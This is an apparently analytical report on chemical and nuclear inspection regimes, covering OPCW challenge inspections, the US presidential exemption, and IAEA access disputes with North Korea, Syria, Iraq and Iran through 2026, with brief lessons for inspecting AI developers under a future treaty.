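The OPCW's Executive Council, a governing body of 41 member states, wants inspections each year in at least half of the states that have plants to inspect, and preferably in 60%. In 2019, inspectors visited plants of the fourth class in 37 states, which met the minimum but missed the preferred level (OPCW, 2020). The plan for 2022 also fell between the two levels, covering 42 of 79 states, or 53%.

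Some governments have complained that inspectors return to the same plants too often. In 2019, OPCW staff changed the method for choosing plants to make a quick return less likely, and the number of repeat visits in the yearly plans fell from 34 in 2020 to 16 in 2022. But by then, three quarters of the states with plants to inspect had few or no unvisited plants left, and the OPCW expected that within a few years only four or five states would still have many.

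This makes the two aims hard to combine. Inspectors must keep returning to small countries where they have already seen nearly everything in order to reach 60% of states every year. They would have to spend most of their time in a handful of large countries to reach the plants that nobody has ever inspected, and the ceiling prevents that.

In *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), the Indian delegation to the OPCW also objected that the organisation planned only 210 industry inspections for 2026, and urged it to return to 241 in 2027. In a separate statement, the delegation argued that the OPCW could afford 241 in both years without raising its budget. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports that in October 2026 the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told diplomats that the OPCW might have to curtail core activities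 because members, above all the United States, were paying their dues late.

### A challenge inspection, step by step

Routine inspections cover only declared sites. A member can look for hidden sites by demanding a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory or under its control. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives members this right, and Part X of its verification annex sets out the procedure.

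To request an inspection, the accusing state writes to the Director-General and the Executive Council. It names the state it wants inspected, the point of entry, and the size and type of the site. It must also say which rule it thinks the other state has broken and provide the information behind its suspicion. It can hold back the exact location until shortly before the team arrives, which limits the damage from a leak in The Hague.

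The Council has 12 hours to block the inspection, and it can do so only if three quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the convention. That takes 31 of 41 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. The inspection goes ahead if the Council does nothing, so eleven members can ensure that it proceeds by not voting to block it, whereas in the UN Security Council one permanent member could block it.

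In a challenge inspection, the host learns the location at least 12 hours before the team reaches the point of entry. Many governments have not made the arrangements that such short notice requires. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), 51 of the 193 members had not designated a point of entry for inspectors by the end of May 2025, and 20 had given no usable information about visas. The convention requires both, and a state that fails to provide them can slow an inspection without refusing it.

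The accuser draws a boundary around the site, at least 10 metres outside any building. The host has 24 hours from the inspectors' arrival in the country to accept it or propose another that encloses all of the accuser's. It must bring the inspectors to the boundary within 36 hours of their arrival, even if the two sides still disagree. They can negotiate there for up to 72 more hours, after which the host's boundary becomes final. The host must let the inspectors inside the accuser's boundary within 108 hours of their arrival. Including the 12 hours' notice, a host that uses every deadline can keep inspectors out for five days after learning the location.

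The annex tries to limit what the host can remove during those five days. Starting 12 hours after the team arrives, the host must record every vehicle that leaves the site. Once the inspectors reach the boundary, they watch the exits themselves and can inspect departing vehicles within limits. They can also take air, soil and waste-water samples from a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the boundary. They may not search people or private cars leaving the site. This gap is tolerable at a chemical plant, because the equipment is bulky and traces of a chemical can stay in the ground. At a data centre, an employee could walk out with a model's weights on a drive in a pocket, and the operator could delete its logs within minutes of the notice. The operator would struggle, however, to remove thousands of chips unnoticed.

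Under **managed access**, inspectors who have entered a site negotiate with the host over what they may see. The host can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit sample tests to whether a listed chemical is present. It can also ask the inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In return, it must allow as much access as it can. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the thing is unrelated to the accusation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. AI inspectors could borrow much of this procedure, but they could not let the host log off the computers they would be there to check.

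No citizen of the accusing or the accused state may serve on the inspection team. The accusing state can send an observer, who may advise the inspectors and stay in contact with that state's embassy but can enter only the places the accused state allows.

The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees. Inspectors send a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their base. Within 20 days of finishing the inspection, they show the host a draft of the final report so that the host can ask them to remove secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. They submit the final version within 30 days. They must report the facts they found, how much access the host gave them, and whether that access was enough. The Council then considers whether the host broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to ask for an inspection. If it finds abuse, it can consider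 making the accuser pay some of the cost.

### Why no state has requested one

No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, when the OPCW reported on its readiness for one, and no request had become public by late 2026. Yet several states have accused others of violations. In *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program*, a memo for a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Tehran, Stricker (2026) writes that the United States and several allies believe Iran has long had an illegal chemical weapons programme. Cuba has accused the United States of violations at its Guantánamo Bay base. In October 2026 Britain told the Executive Council that Russia had repeatedly used Novichok nerve agents (FCDO, *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*).

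One explanation is fear of retaliation. An accused state can demand an inspection in return, and it would need only a plausible suspicion for the Council to let the inspection proceed. That could deter a government with many secret military sites, even one that has no chemical weapons. This explanation fits the United States and Russia well, but it doesn't easily explain why nearly two hundred states, many with little to hide, have all gone almost thirty years without demanding such an inspection.

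A wrong accusation would also do harm, and even a correct one could easily look wrong. Suppose a government is 80% sure that a rival keeps illegal weapons at a certain site, and that inspectors would find weapons there half the time if the rival had five days' warning. The inspection then has a 60% chance of finding nothing. That result should lower the government's confidence only from 80% to about 67%, but the rival would present it as an acquittal, and many other states would probably accept that. The accuser would also have revealed some of its intelligence. It also has to name the right site. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions in Syria in 2026, but by then the government that had hidden them had fallen and its successor was helping with the search.

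A third explanation is that powerful allies protect violators. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, claim that challenge inspections go unused when a violator has a great power as its patron. The obvious example is Syria, whose main ally was Russia. In April 2018 a helicopter dropped a gas-cylinder bomb on the rebel-held town of Douma, killing about 43 people, according to Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. No member of the convention requested a challenge inspection. Russia could not have vetoed one, and could have protected Syria only afterwards, by blocking any penalty in the Security Council. That prospect might well make a government wonder whether an inspection is worth the trouble. But nobody has used a challenge inspection under the convention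 against a state without a patron either, so we can't tell from the record whether patrons made the difference.

Governments also have easier ways to raise doubts. Under another part of Article IX, a member can ask the Council to obtain an explanation from a state the member suspects. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom did so in March 2026, and Russia responded eight days later, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). France sent another letter in May. The exchange took the five governments very little effort, and they risked nothing worse than an unhelpful reply.

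A state that suffers an attack can also invite the OPCW to examine evidence on its territory, as Britain did after the Novichok poisoning in Salisbury in 2018. The OPCW has carried out various special missions in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. An invited team can identify a poison and perhaps help to trace it, but it can't inspect the laboratory suspected of making it. Challenge inspections are meant to give inspectors access to such sites.

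The best explanation for the lack of requests seems to be that states have easier options and that an inspection is unlikely to find a violation, since both apply to almost any accuser and any accused. Fear of a challenge inspection may also have deterred some violations, but we can't tell from a record with no requests. The record does show that states can leave a strong legal right to inspect one another unused for decades, even while they accuse one another of cheating.

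### The American exemption

The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, and Congress passed the law implementing it in October 1998. That law lets the President refuse an inspection of any facility in the country simply by determining that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States".

This power is broad. It covers both routine and challenge inspections, and the word "may" sets a low threshold. The section requires the President to act consistently with the aim of eliminating chemical weapons, but it doesn't require him to offer inspectors another way to settle their question.

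The convention grants no such power. Managed access lets a host protect national security by covering equipment or closing off a room, but the host still has to let inspectors onto the site. The convention also forbids reservations to its articles, so a state can't join on the condition that it may refuse challenge inspections. Under a general rule of international law, a government can't use its own legislation as an excuse for breaking a treaty. A President who turned inspectors away from a site they had a right to enter would therefore put the United States in breach of the convention, even though US law allows the refusal.

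American law also requires the government to get a criminal search warrant if a site's owner does not consent to a challenge inspection. The judge must see evidence that a violation is probable. The convention partly allows for this by letting a host take account of its constitutional rules on searches. But a warrant could be hard to get in time, especially if the accuser had kept its best evidence secret. The President can also object to individual inspectors, and under the U.S. Code no court may review the objection. Anyone else, including a company, breaks the law by wilfully refusing entry to an authorised inspection.

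The exemption may matter less in practice than it first appears. Any government that controls its territory can physically keep inspectors out, with or without a statute. No President is known to have used the power, and OPCW inspectors have visited American plants for years. A refusal would also be embarrassing, because the Council would quickly learn of it and other members would ask what the United States was hiding.

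Still, the provision weakens equality between the parties. Because of it, American officials who wanted to admit inspectors could not argue that the law left the President no choice. They would have to persuade him that the inspection was worth the risk. The provision also gives other governments an argument for refusing. If the United States demanded entry to a military site in Iran, Iran could point out that an American President may refuse the same demand. Any member could also pass a similar law.

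The nuclear treaty's exemption is in its text, so governments could weigh it before they joined. The chemical treaty gives the United States the same inspection duties as everyone else, and the exception comes from a law Congress passed eighteen months after the country joined. Governments negotiating an AI treaty could guard against such later exceptions by reading one another's implementing laws before they join.

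## Refused inspections in North Korea, Syria and Iraq

The nuclear counterpart of the challenge inspection is the special inspection. The IAEA has demanded one from an unwilling government only once, in North Korea in 1993, and North Korea refused. Syria kept inspectors away from a bombed reactor site for years, but the IAEA never demanded a special inspection there. Iraq had just lost a war when the UN Security Council ordered it to let inspectors see whatever they wanted.

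### The steps of a special inspection

A special inspection can take inspectors beyond the agreed points of a routine visit. Paragraph 73 of the IAEA's model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972), allows one in two situations. The first is when inspectors want to check a special report from the state, such as one about a possible loss of material. The second is when the IAEA considers that the state's information, including its explanations, "is not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". The IAEA doesn't have to show that the state has hidden anything, and no other state has to make an accusation.

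Under paragraph 77, the IAEA and the state must then consult at once. The IAEA can add inspections at places it already visits, but it needs the state's agreement to see new places or records. If they disagree, the state can put its case to the IAEA's Board of Governors, and either side can take the dispute to three arbitrators, whose decision binds both. Arbitration could easily take months, which would give a government time to clear out a building. Paragraph 18 therefore lets the Board call on the state to grant access without delay, even during a dispute, if the Board decides that access is essential and urgent. Unlike the chemical treaty, the model agreement sets no deadline in hours for admitting inspectors.

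If the state still refuses, the Board can find under paragraph 19 that the IAEA is unable to verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons. The Board doesn't need evidence of a weapon, because a refusal can itself make verification impossible. It must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board. It may then report the matter to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

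The Board can also cut off the IAEA's technical aid and ask for the return of equipment supplied through the agency, and the IAEA can suspend the state's rights as a member. These penalties matter only to a government that wants something from the IAEA. The agency can't force its way into a building. In *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (UN Institute for Disarmament Research, 2020), Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, therefore treats reporting as the agency's main means of enforcement.

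### North Korea's two waste sites

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. In May it declared its nuclear material, including a small amount of plutonium. It said it had extracted this plutonium from the used fuel of its reactor at Yongbyon in a single operation in 1990.

Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from the process. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel as several isotopes, in proportions that depend on how long the fuel was in the reactor. A batch of plutonium should therefore match its waste, and both should match the reactor's history. By July the inspectors had found that the plutonium did not fit the declared history of the fuel and that the waste did not fit the plutonium. North Korea might have extracted more plutonium than it had declared, and the IAEA could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

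Samples from other waste might have settled the question. American satellite images showed two structures that looked like nuclear waste stores and that North Korea had left out of its declaration. It had camouflaged them with planted trees and other means. In September 1992 it let IAEA officials briefly visit one of the sites, where they saw what appeared to be a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that the building had another level below ground.

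On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection of both sites. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea objected that the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear activities, and that the IAEA had used information from a third party. The IAEA replied that its doubts had first come from its own samples, and that a site's military character did not exempt it from inspection. It also offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets, provided that inspectors could still do their work and take samples.

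On 25 February the Board declared access essential and urgent and gave North Korea a month to allow it. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, citing a joint American and South Korean military exercise and accusing IAEA officials of taking sides. On 1 April the Board found that North Korea had breached its safeguards agreement and that the IAEA could not rule out diversion of nuclear material, and it referred the case to the Security Council. The referral came 51 days after Blix's request and about nine months after the first mismatch.

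North Korea's complaint about third-party information deserves some weight, because the United States was its enemy and had chosen which pictures to hand over. Russia later raised much the same worry about the state-level concept. But a rule against using such information would have left inspectors with few ways to find undeclared sites. In this case, the IAEA also had its own laboratory results.

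In May 1993 the Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider withdrawing from the NPT and to admit inspectors, but imposed no penalty. The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, and North Korea suspended its notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In February 1994 it agreed to inspections of its seven declared installations, but not of the two waste sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Agrees to Inspection of 7 Nuclear Sites*.

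That spring North Korea began unloading the reactor's used fuel without allowing the IAEA's standard checks. This removed a second way to work out how much plutonium it had made, since measurements of the fuel rods could have shown how long each had been in the reactor. In June the Board suspended the agency's non-medical aid to North Korea, which withdrew from the IAEA three days later.

The United States then made a deal with North Korea outside the safeguards procedure. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme and let IAEA inspectors monitor the freeze. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and two modern power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. North Korea did not have to account for its past plutonium until a significant portion of the reactor project was complete, but it had to do so before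 key nuclear parts were delivered. The project never reached that stage, and inspectors never sampled the waste at the two sites.

North Korea thus gained something from its refusal, and other governments could see that. But the main alternative was sanctions, which it had warned it might treat as an act of war. The freeze also stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, which the IAEA's procedure had failed to do. It did not stop North Korea from working secretly on enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb.

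In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea about the enrichment work, and the oil deliveries stopped in December. At the end of the year North Korea told the inspectors to leave and announced its withdrawal from the NPT, effective January 2003. It tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea return to the treaty, more than thirteen years after the Board first referred the case. Inspectors came back in 2007 to confirm that the Yongbyon plants were shut down, but not to verify nuclear material. They left again in April 2009, and the IAEA has since relied on satellite images and other outside information.

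### Syria's bombed reactor

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The IAEA received intelligence about the building only in April 2008, when the United States said it had been a nuclear reactor. By then Syria had cleared the wreckage and put up another building there. Syria let inspectors in once, in June 2008, and they found particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria claimed the uranium had come from Israeli munitions, which the IAEA thought unlikely.

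Syria allowed no second visit and kept inspectors out of other places that the IAEA thought were connected with the reactor. Board members disagreed about what to do and passed no resolution until June 2011. By then the IAEA had concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board found Syria in breach for building it secretly and withholding its design, and referred the case to the Security Council, which took no action. Russia and China, which both have vetoes on the Council, had voted against the referral.

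The IAEA never formally requested a special inspection in Syria. One likely reason is that its Board was divided, and the agency would have needed the Board's support if Syria refused. The North Korean precedent probably also discouraged a request. Without a formal request, the Board had to base its finding on what inspectors could establish about a destroyed building rather than on an indisputable refusal.

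Meanwhile, the IAEA continued to issue annual conclusions about the material Syria had declared. According to UNIDIR, it found for 2018 that all of this material had remained in peaceful use. The conclusion was accurate, but it did not cover the uranium and the reactor that Syria had not declared.

Access in Syria improved somewhat in 2024, while President Bashar al-Assad was still in power, and inspectors visited some of the related sites, News-Press NOW reports. Samples from one of three locations contained many particles of processed natural uranium, according to Arms Control Today (2025). Assad fell in December 2024, and the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, agreed in June 2025 to unrestricted access. His officials said at first that they had no information explaining the particles, according to SpaceWar.

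In July 2026 Syria's new government told the IAEA about nuclear material in the country and invited inspectors to examine it. The inspectors visited a store near Damascus that held several tonnes of natural uranium metal and another site with a large amount of graphite, according to UNN's *The IAEA gained access to undeclared nuclear sites in Syria*. Both materials are used in reactors of the kind North Korea built at Yongbyon. Fayez and Dincel (2026) report in *Syria grants IAEA access to Deir ez-Zor site for 1st time* that the inspectors also began excavating at Dair Alzour, which they had not visited since 2008.

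On 1 September 2026 the IAEA confirmed that the building had been a reactor under construction. It also identified a plant for making reactor fuel and a site for storing it, according to Mediafax's *Siria construia în secret un reactor nuclear sub regimul lui Bashar al-Assad*. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the agency now considers its outstanding questions about Syria resolved.

The 2011 judgement was therefore right, but it was confirmed only under a new government that had little reason to protect its predecessor's secrets. American diplomacy also helped to arrange the August 2026 visits, according to Ya Libnan's *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026). Similarly, in 1992 a new government in Romania reported secret experiments under the old one and itself asked for a special inspection.

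Inspectors could wait in Syria because uranium remains detectable for decades. If a data centre were opened to inspectors only after eighteen years, its chips would probably have been scrapped and its logs erased.

### Iraq under Security Council orders

Inspectors in Iraq worked under Security Council Resolution 687, which set the terms for ending the Gulf War in April 1991, so they did not depend on the government's consent to a special inspection. The resolution required Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. An embargo on Iraqi oil was to continue until Iraq had complied.

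Iraq still obstructed the inspectors. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when an IAEA team tried to photograph trucks carrying equipment for enriching uranium. In August the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 707, which demanded unrestricted access to any place the inspectors wanted to see, including those where Iraq had already turned them away. It also required Iraq to allow inspection flights over the whole country and to stop hiding or moving equipment. A month later, Iraqi forces kept inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because they would not hand back documents about the nuclear weapons programme. Iraq let them leave with the documents after the Council intervened.

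Disputes continued for years, especially over presidential palaces and the offices of the security services. In 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating. The inspectors withdrew in December, shortly before American and British aircraft bombed the country for four days. They could not return until November 2002.

Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying for foreign governments, and this was partly true. UNSCOM relied on experts and intelligence supplied by governments, and it listened to Iraqi radio traffic to find out how Iraq was hiding weapons. In March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had also hidden its own eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's network of remote cameras without telling UNSCOM. The equipment let the United States listen to the Iraqi military for its own purposes while it was considering air strikes.

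Spying gave Iraq a real grievance and other governments a reason to distrust inspectors, but it can't explain all of Iraq's obstruction, since the warning shots came within weeks of the first inspections. When the Security Council replaced UNSCOM in 1999 with a new commission, UNMOVIC, it made the staff UN employees instead of people lent and paid by their governments. That reduced divided loyalties, though inspectors still needed intelligence from states to find hidden sites.

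Ordinary nuclear safeguards have two protections against such misuse. The IAEA is barred from passing what it learns in one state to another, and a state can object to individual inspectors, although the IAEA's Board may act if repeated objections impede inspections. An AI inspectorate would need at least as much protection, because a stolen copy of a model's weights could be worth more to a rival than anything an inspector could take from a nuclear plant.

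The inspections in Iraq worked despite the obstruction. By 1998 the IAEA had removed Iraq's weapons-grade nuclear material and destroyed the main equipment and buildings of the weapons programme. UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons. In early 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Laura Rockwood notes in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, published in Arms Control Today, that the agency admitted it could not prove that no such programme existed, and that its conclusion was right. After the invasion of March 2003, an American-led search team confirmed that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991, and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

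The Security Council's orders gave inspectors far more access than they got in North Korea or in Assad's Syria. Iraq accepted the orders because it had lost a war, was under an embargo and faced further attack. Even good inspections did not prevent a war. American officials cited Iraq's long record of obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons and gave it more weight than the inspectors' failure to find any.

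### How the Board has treated different states

By 2020 the Director General had reported eight states to the Board for breaching comprehensive safeguards agreements. The Board referred Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria to the Security Council for action. It reported Romania and Libya to the Council for information only and did not refer South Korea or Egypt.

South Korea's case looks the most like favouritism. It is an American ally, and its scientists had secretly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. In 2004 the Director General called this a matter of serious concern but avoided the term "non-compliance", and the Board made no finding of non-compliance. Earlier that year, the Board had found Libya in non-compliance, although Libya had disclosed its programme and was cooperating fully.

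South Korea had enriched only milligrams of uranium in laboratory experiments, which it reported itself, whereas Libya had spent more than a decade trying to build an enrichment capability. Governments that admitted a breach and opened their sites generally got milder treatment than those that resisted, which gives states a good reason to cooperate. But under the IAEA's statute the Board "shall" report non-compliance, while under the model agreement it "may" report a failure to verify. In practice the Board decides case by case, so a state can't be sure whether its conduct or its allies will influence the decision more.

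### What a refusal proves

North Korea and Syria both refused access while hiding something. But Iraq kept obstructing inspectors in the late 1990s, when it no longer had a nuclear weapons programme. How much a refusal should raise suspicion depends largely on how often states with nothing to hide also refuse.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of states are violating a treaty and that 90% of them refuse a demanded inspection. The table compares two possible refusal rates among compliant states, which might refuse an inspection in order to protect military or commercial secrets.

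| Out of 1,000 states receiving a demand | 30% of compliant states refuse | 2% of compliant states refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Violators that refuse | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Compliant states that refuse | 285 of 950 | 19 of 950 |
| Chance that a refusing state is in breach | 45/330, or about 14% | 45/64, or about 70% |

In the first case, a refusal should raise the estimated probability of a violation from 5% to only 14%, and a rule that treated every refusal as a violation would wrongly condemn 285 states to catch 45. In the second case, the same refusal makes a violation more likely than not, even though violators behave the same way in both cases. Managed access could bring a regime closer to the second case, because a state that can cover its secrets during an inspection has less need to keep inspectors out. North Korea refused despite the IAEA's offer to discuss such arrangements, which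 made its refusal more damning.

The chance of a breach after a refusal also depends on the earlier evidence. The 5% starting estimate would suit a state picked at random, but inspectors usually demand special access because something already looks wrong. If a mismatch like North Korea's had put the chance of a breach at 50%, a refusal would raise it to 75% at the first rate of honest refusals and to about 98% at the second. Most of the case against North Korea came from the samples, and the refusal added to it.

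Once other governments start to treat refusal as near-proof of guilt, some violators may also clean up a site and let the inspectors in. Suppose that only 40% of violators now refused, while 2% of compliant states still did. The chance that a refusing state was in breach would then fall from 70% to 51%. Admitting inspectors would also be less reassuring, because about 3% of the states that did so would be violators, compared with 0.5% before. Those violators would risk leaving traces behind, as Syria did. In 2008, inspectors found uranium particles at a site it had already cleared.

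## Iran's withdrawal of access

Iran closed its nuclear programme to inspectors in stages without leaving the NPT. In 2021 it ended extra monitoring, most of which it had accepted voluntarily. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, it also refused inspections that its comprehensive safeguards agreement requires. By November 2026 the IAEA's inspectors could visit only the power station at Bushehr.

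### The end of extra monitoring

In 2015 Iran made a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. Iran also accepted more monitoring than its safeguards agreement required. It applied the Additional Protocol without ratifying it, and it let inspectors follow the manufacture of centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although the IAEA had been reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

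On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol and closed the centrifuge workshops to inspectors. Cameras there continued to record, but Iran kept the footage. In June 2022 the IAEA's Board criticised Iran for not cooperating with an investigation into undeclared uranium, and Iran took down 27 cameras. In September 2023 it barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, using a state's right to object to individual inspectors.

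Most of these steps were probably lawful. Iran had never ratified the protocol, and it could argue that the United States had abandoned the bargain first. But in February 2021 Iran also stopped following a rule called modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to send the IAEA design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear plant. The older rule allowed states to wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2026) maintains that Iran accepted the modified rule in 2003 and can't drop it without the agency's consent.

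### Uranium at undeclared places

In 2019 and 2020, inspectors had used the extra access under the Additional Protocol to visit three places that Iran had not declared, Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, and had found man-made uranium particles at each. Iran either gave no explanation or gave one that the IAEA did not find technically credible, and it tried to clean up the sites.

In *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, delivered in June 2025, Grossi reported that the three places had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The IAEA could not tell whether the uranium from that programme was still outside safeguards. The findings showed that Iran's declarations had been incomplete, but not that it was building a bomb in 2025. Inspectors discovered the omissions through a kind of visit that Iran has not allowed since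 2021.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an immediate visit. Israel attacked the next morning, and the visit never took place. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

### Bombed sites and undamaged ones

The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and Israel's attacks lasted until 24 June. The IAEA stopped inspecting when the attacks began and had decided by the end of the month to withdraw its staff for their safety, so Iran did not have to turn anyone away at first. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran's stated reasons were safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security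 Council* (2026).

Inspectors returned to Bushehr at the end of August. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume work elsewhere. Iran promised to report as soon as possible on the bombed plants and the nuclear material in them. At the undamaged plants, the IAEA would keep giving advance notice of its visits.

The agreement worked fairly well for the undamaged plants. Iran allowed only one visit, to a research reactor, from the first group that the IAEA announced in Tehran and Isfahan. But by the end of February 2026, inspectors had been to every undamaged plant except a power station in the early stages of construction, which held no nuclear material. They had not seen any of the bombed plants, and Iran had not sent the promised report.

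| Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities | Number | Inspected between the June 2025 attacks and 27 February 2026 | Inspected from March to mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged in June 2025 | 13 | 12 | 3, all at Bushehr |
| Damaged in June 2025 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### The automatic return of UN sanctions

While inspectors were negotiating access, Britain, France and Germany were bringing back the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had removed. Security Council Resolution 2231 let any country in the deal complain to the Council that another was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The sanctions then returned automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Russia and China could not veto the sanctions' return, and any permanent member that wanted them back could veto that resolution. The chemical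 weapons treaty similarly lets a challenge inspection proceed unless the OPCW's Executive Council votes to block it.

The three governments complained on 28 August 2025, after offering to delay the sanctions if Iran restored access, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They had little time to wait for results, because their power to restore the sanctions was due to expire with Resolution 2231 in October 2025, ten years after the deal's adoption day, under the text reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The Cairo agreement came twelve days into the 30-day period and did not change their minds.

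Six older Security Council resolutions applied again from 28 September. They require Iran to suspend all enrichment, reprocessing of used fuel and heavy-water projects, and the IAEA to verify the suspension. Iran, backed by Russia and China, regards their return as void. On 20 November the IAEA's Board asked Grossi to report on how Iran was carrying out the resolutions, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. The automatic procedure prevented a veto from blocking the sanctions, but it could not make Iran open the bombed plants and probably made Iran less willing to do so.

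### The events of 2026

In February 2026 the IAEA asked to inspect a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. Satellite images showed vehicles coming and going around the entrance. Iran replied that the tunnels had been the target of illegal attacks. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and striking some nuclear sites. Inspections stopped for a second time.

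Since then inspectors have worked only at Bushehr. They went there at the beginning of June, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), and again in September and October. Iran no longer admits them to the Tehran research reactor or to a nearby laboratory, though it admitted them to both in 2025. Before the second war, whether inspectors could enter a plant depended largely on its condition. Now Iran admits them only to Bushehr, which is among its least sensitive sites because Russia built the power station and supplies its fuel.

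Diplomacy briefly offered a way to restore access. The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published a Persian text of the IAEA's November report, which describes a memorandum that Presidents Donald Trump and Masoud Pezeshkian signed on 17 June. With a final deal, Iran's enriched uranium might have been diluted inside the country under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, and eleven days later an Iranian deputy foreign minister announced that Iran was taking countermeasures.

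On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, reportedly by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. It was the first such referral of Iran in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The four governments that proposed the referral argued in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that the IAEA's statute had required it since the finding of June 2025. They said the Board had waited more than a year to give Iran time to cooperate.

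The referral has had little visible effect. The old sanctions were already back, and Russia and China can veto new ones. Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* reports that in November those two countries joined Iran in a statement to the Board. They argued that inspections could fully resume only after the attacks and threats had ended and Iran had credible assurances that neither would recur. Al-Manar belongs to Hezbollah, an ally of Iran, but Iranian officials have taken the same position elsewhere. On 15 November the deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi ruled out access to the damaged plants until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions were met, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

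Grossi had offered in October to revise the Cairo agreement, and in November he urged Iran to take gradual, technical steps that would let inspectors return. Four days after Gharibabadi's refusal, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

### The break in the record

Nuclear inspectors can't watch all of a country's uranium constantly. They measure a stock once, put seals and cameras on it, and check the state's reports of each later change. As long as the seals hold and the reports match, they can rely on the earlier measurement. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. When it is lost, inspectors can measure how much uranium is there that day, but they may not be able to find out what happened in between.

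The record of enriched uranium in Iran ends on 13 June 2025. The table shows the stock on that date, as estimated in the IAEA's November 2025 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*. Most of it was uranium hexafluoride, the compound fed into centrifuges.

| Enriched uranium in Iran, 13 June 2025 | Kilograms of uranium |
|---|---|
| Hexafluoride enriched up to 2% | 2,391.1 |
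| Hexafluoride enriched up to 5% | 6,024.4 |
| Hexafluoride enriched up to 20% | 184.1 |
| Hexafluoride enriched up to 60% | 440.9 |
| Other chemical forms | 834.4 |
| Total | 9,874.9 |

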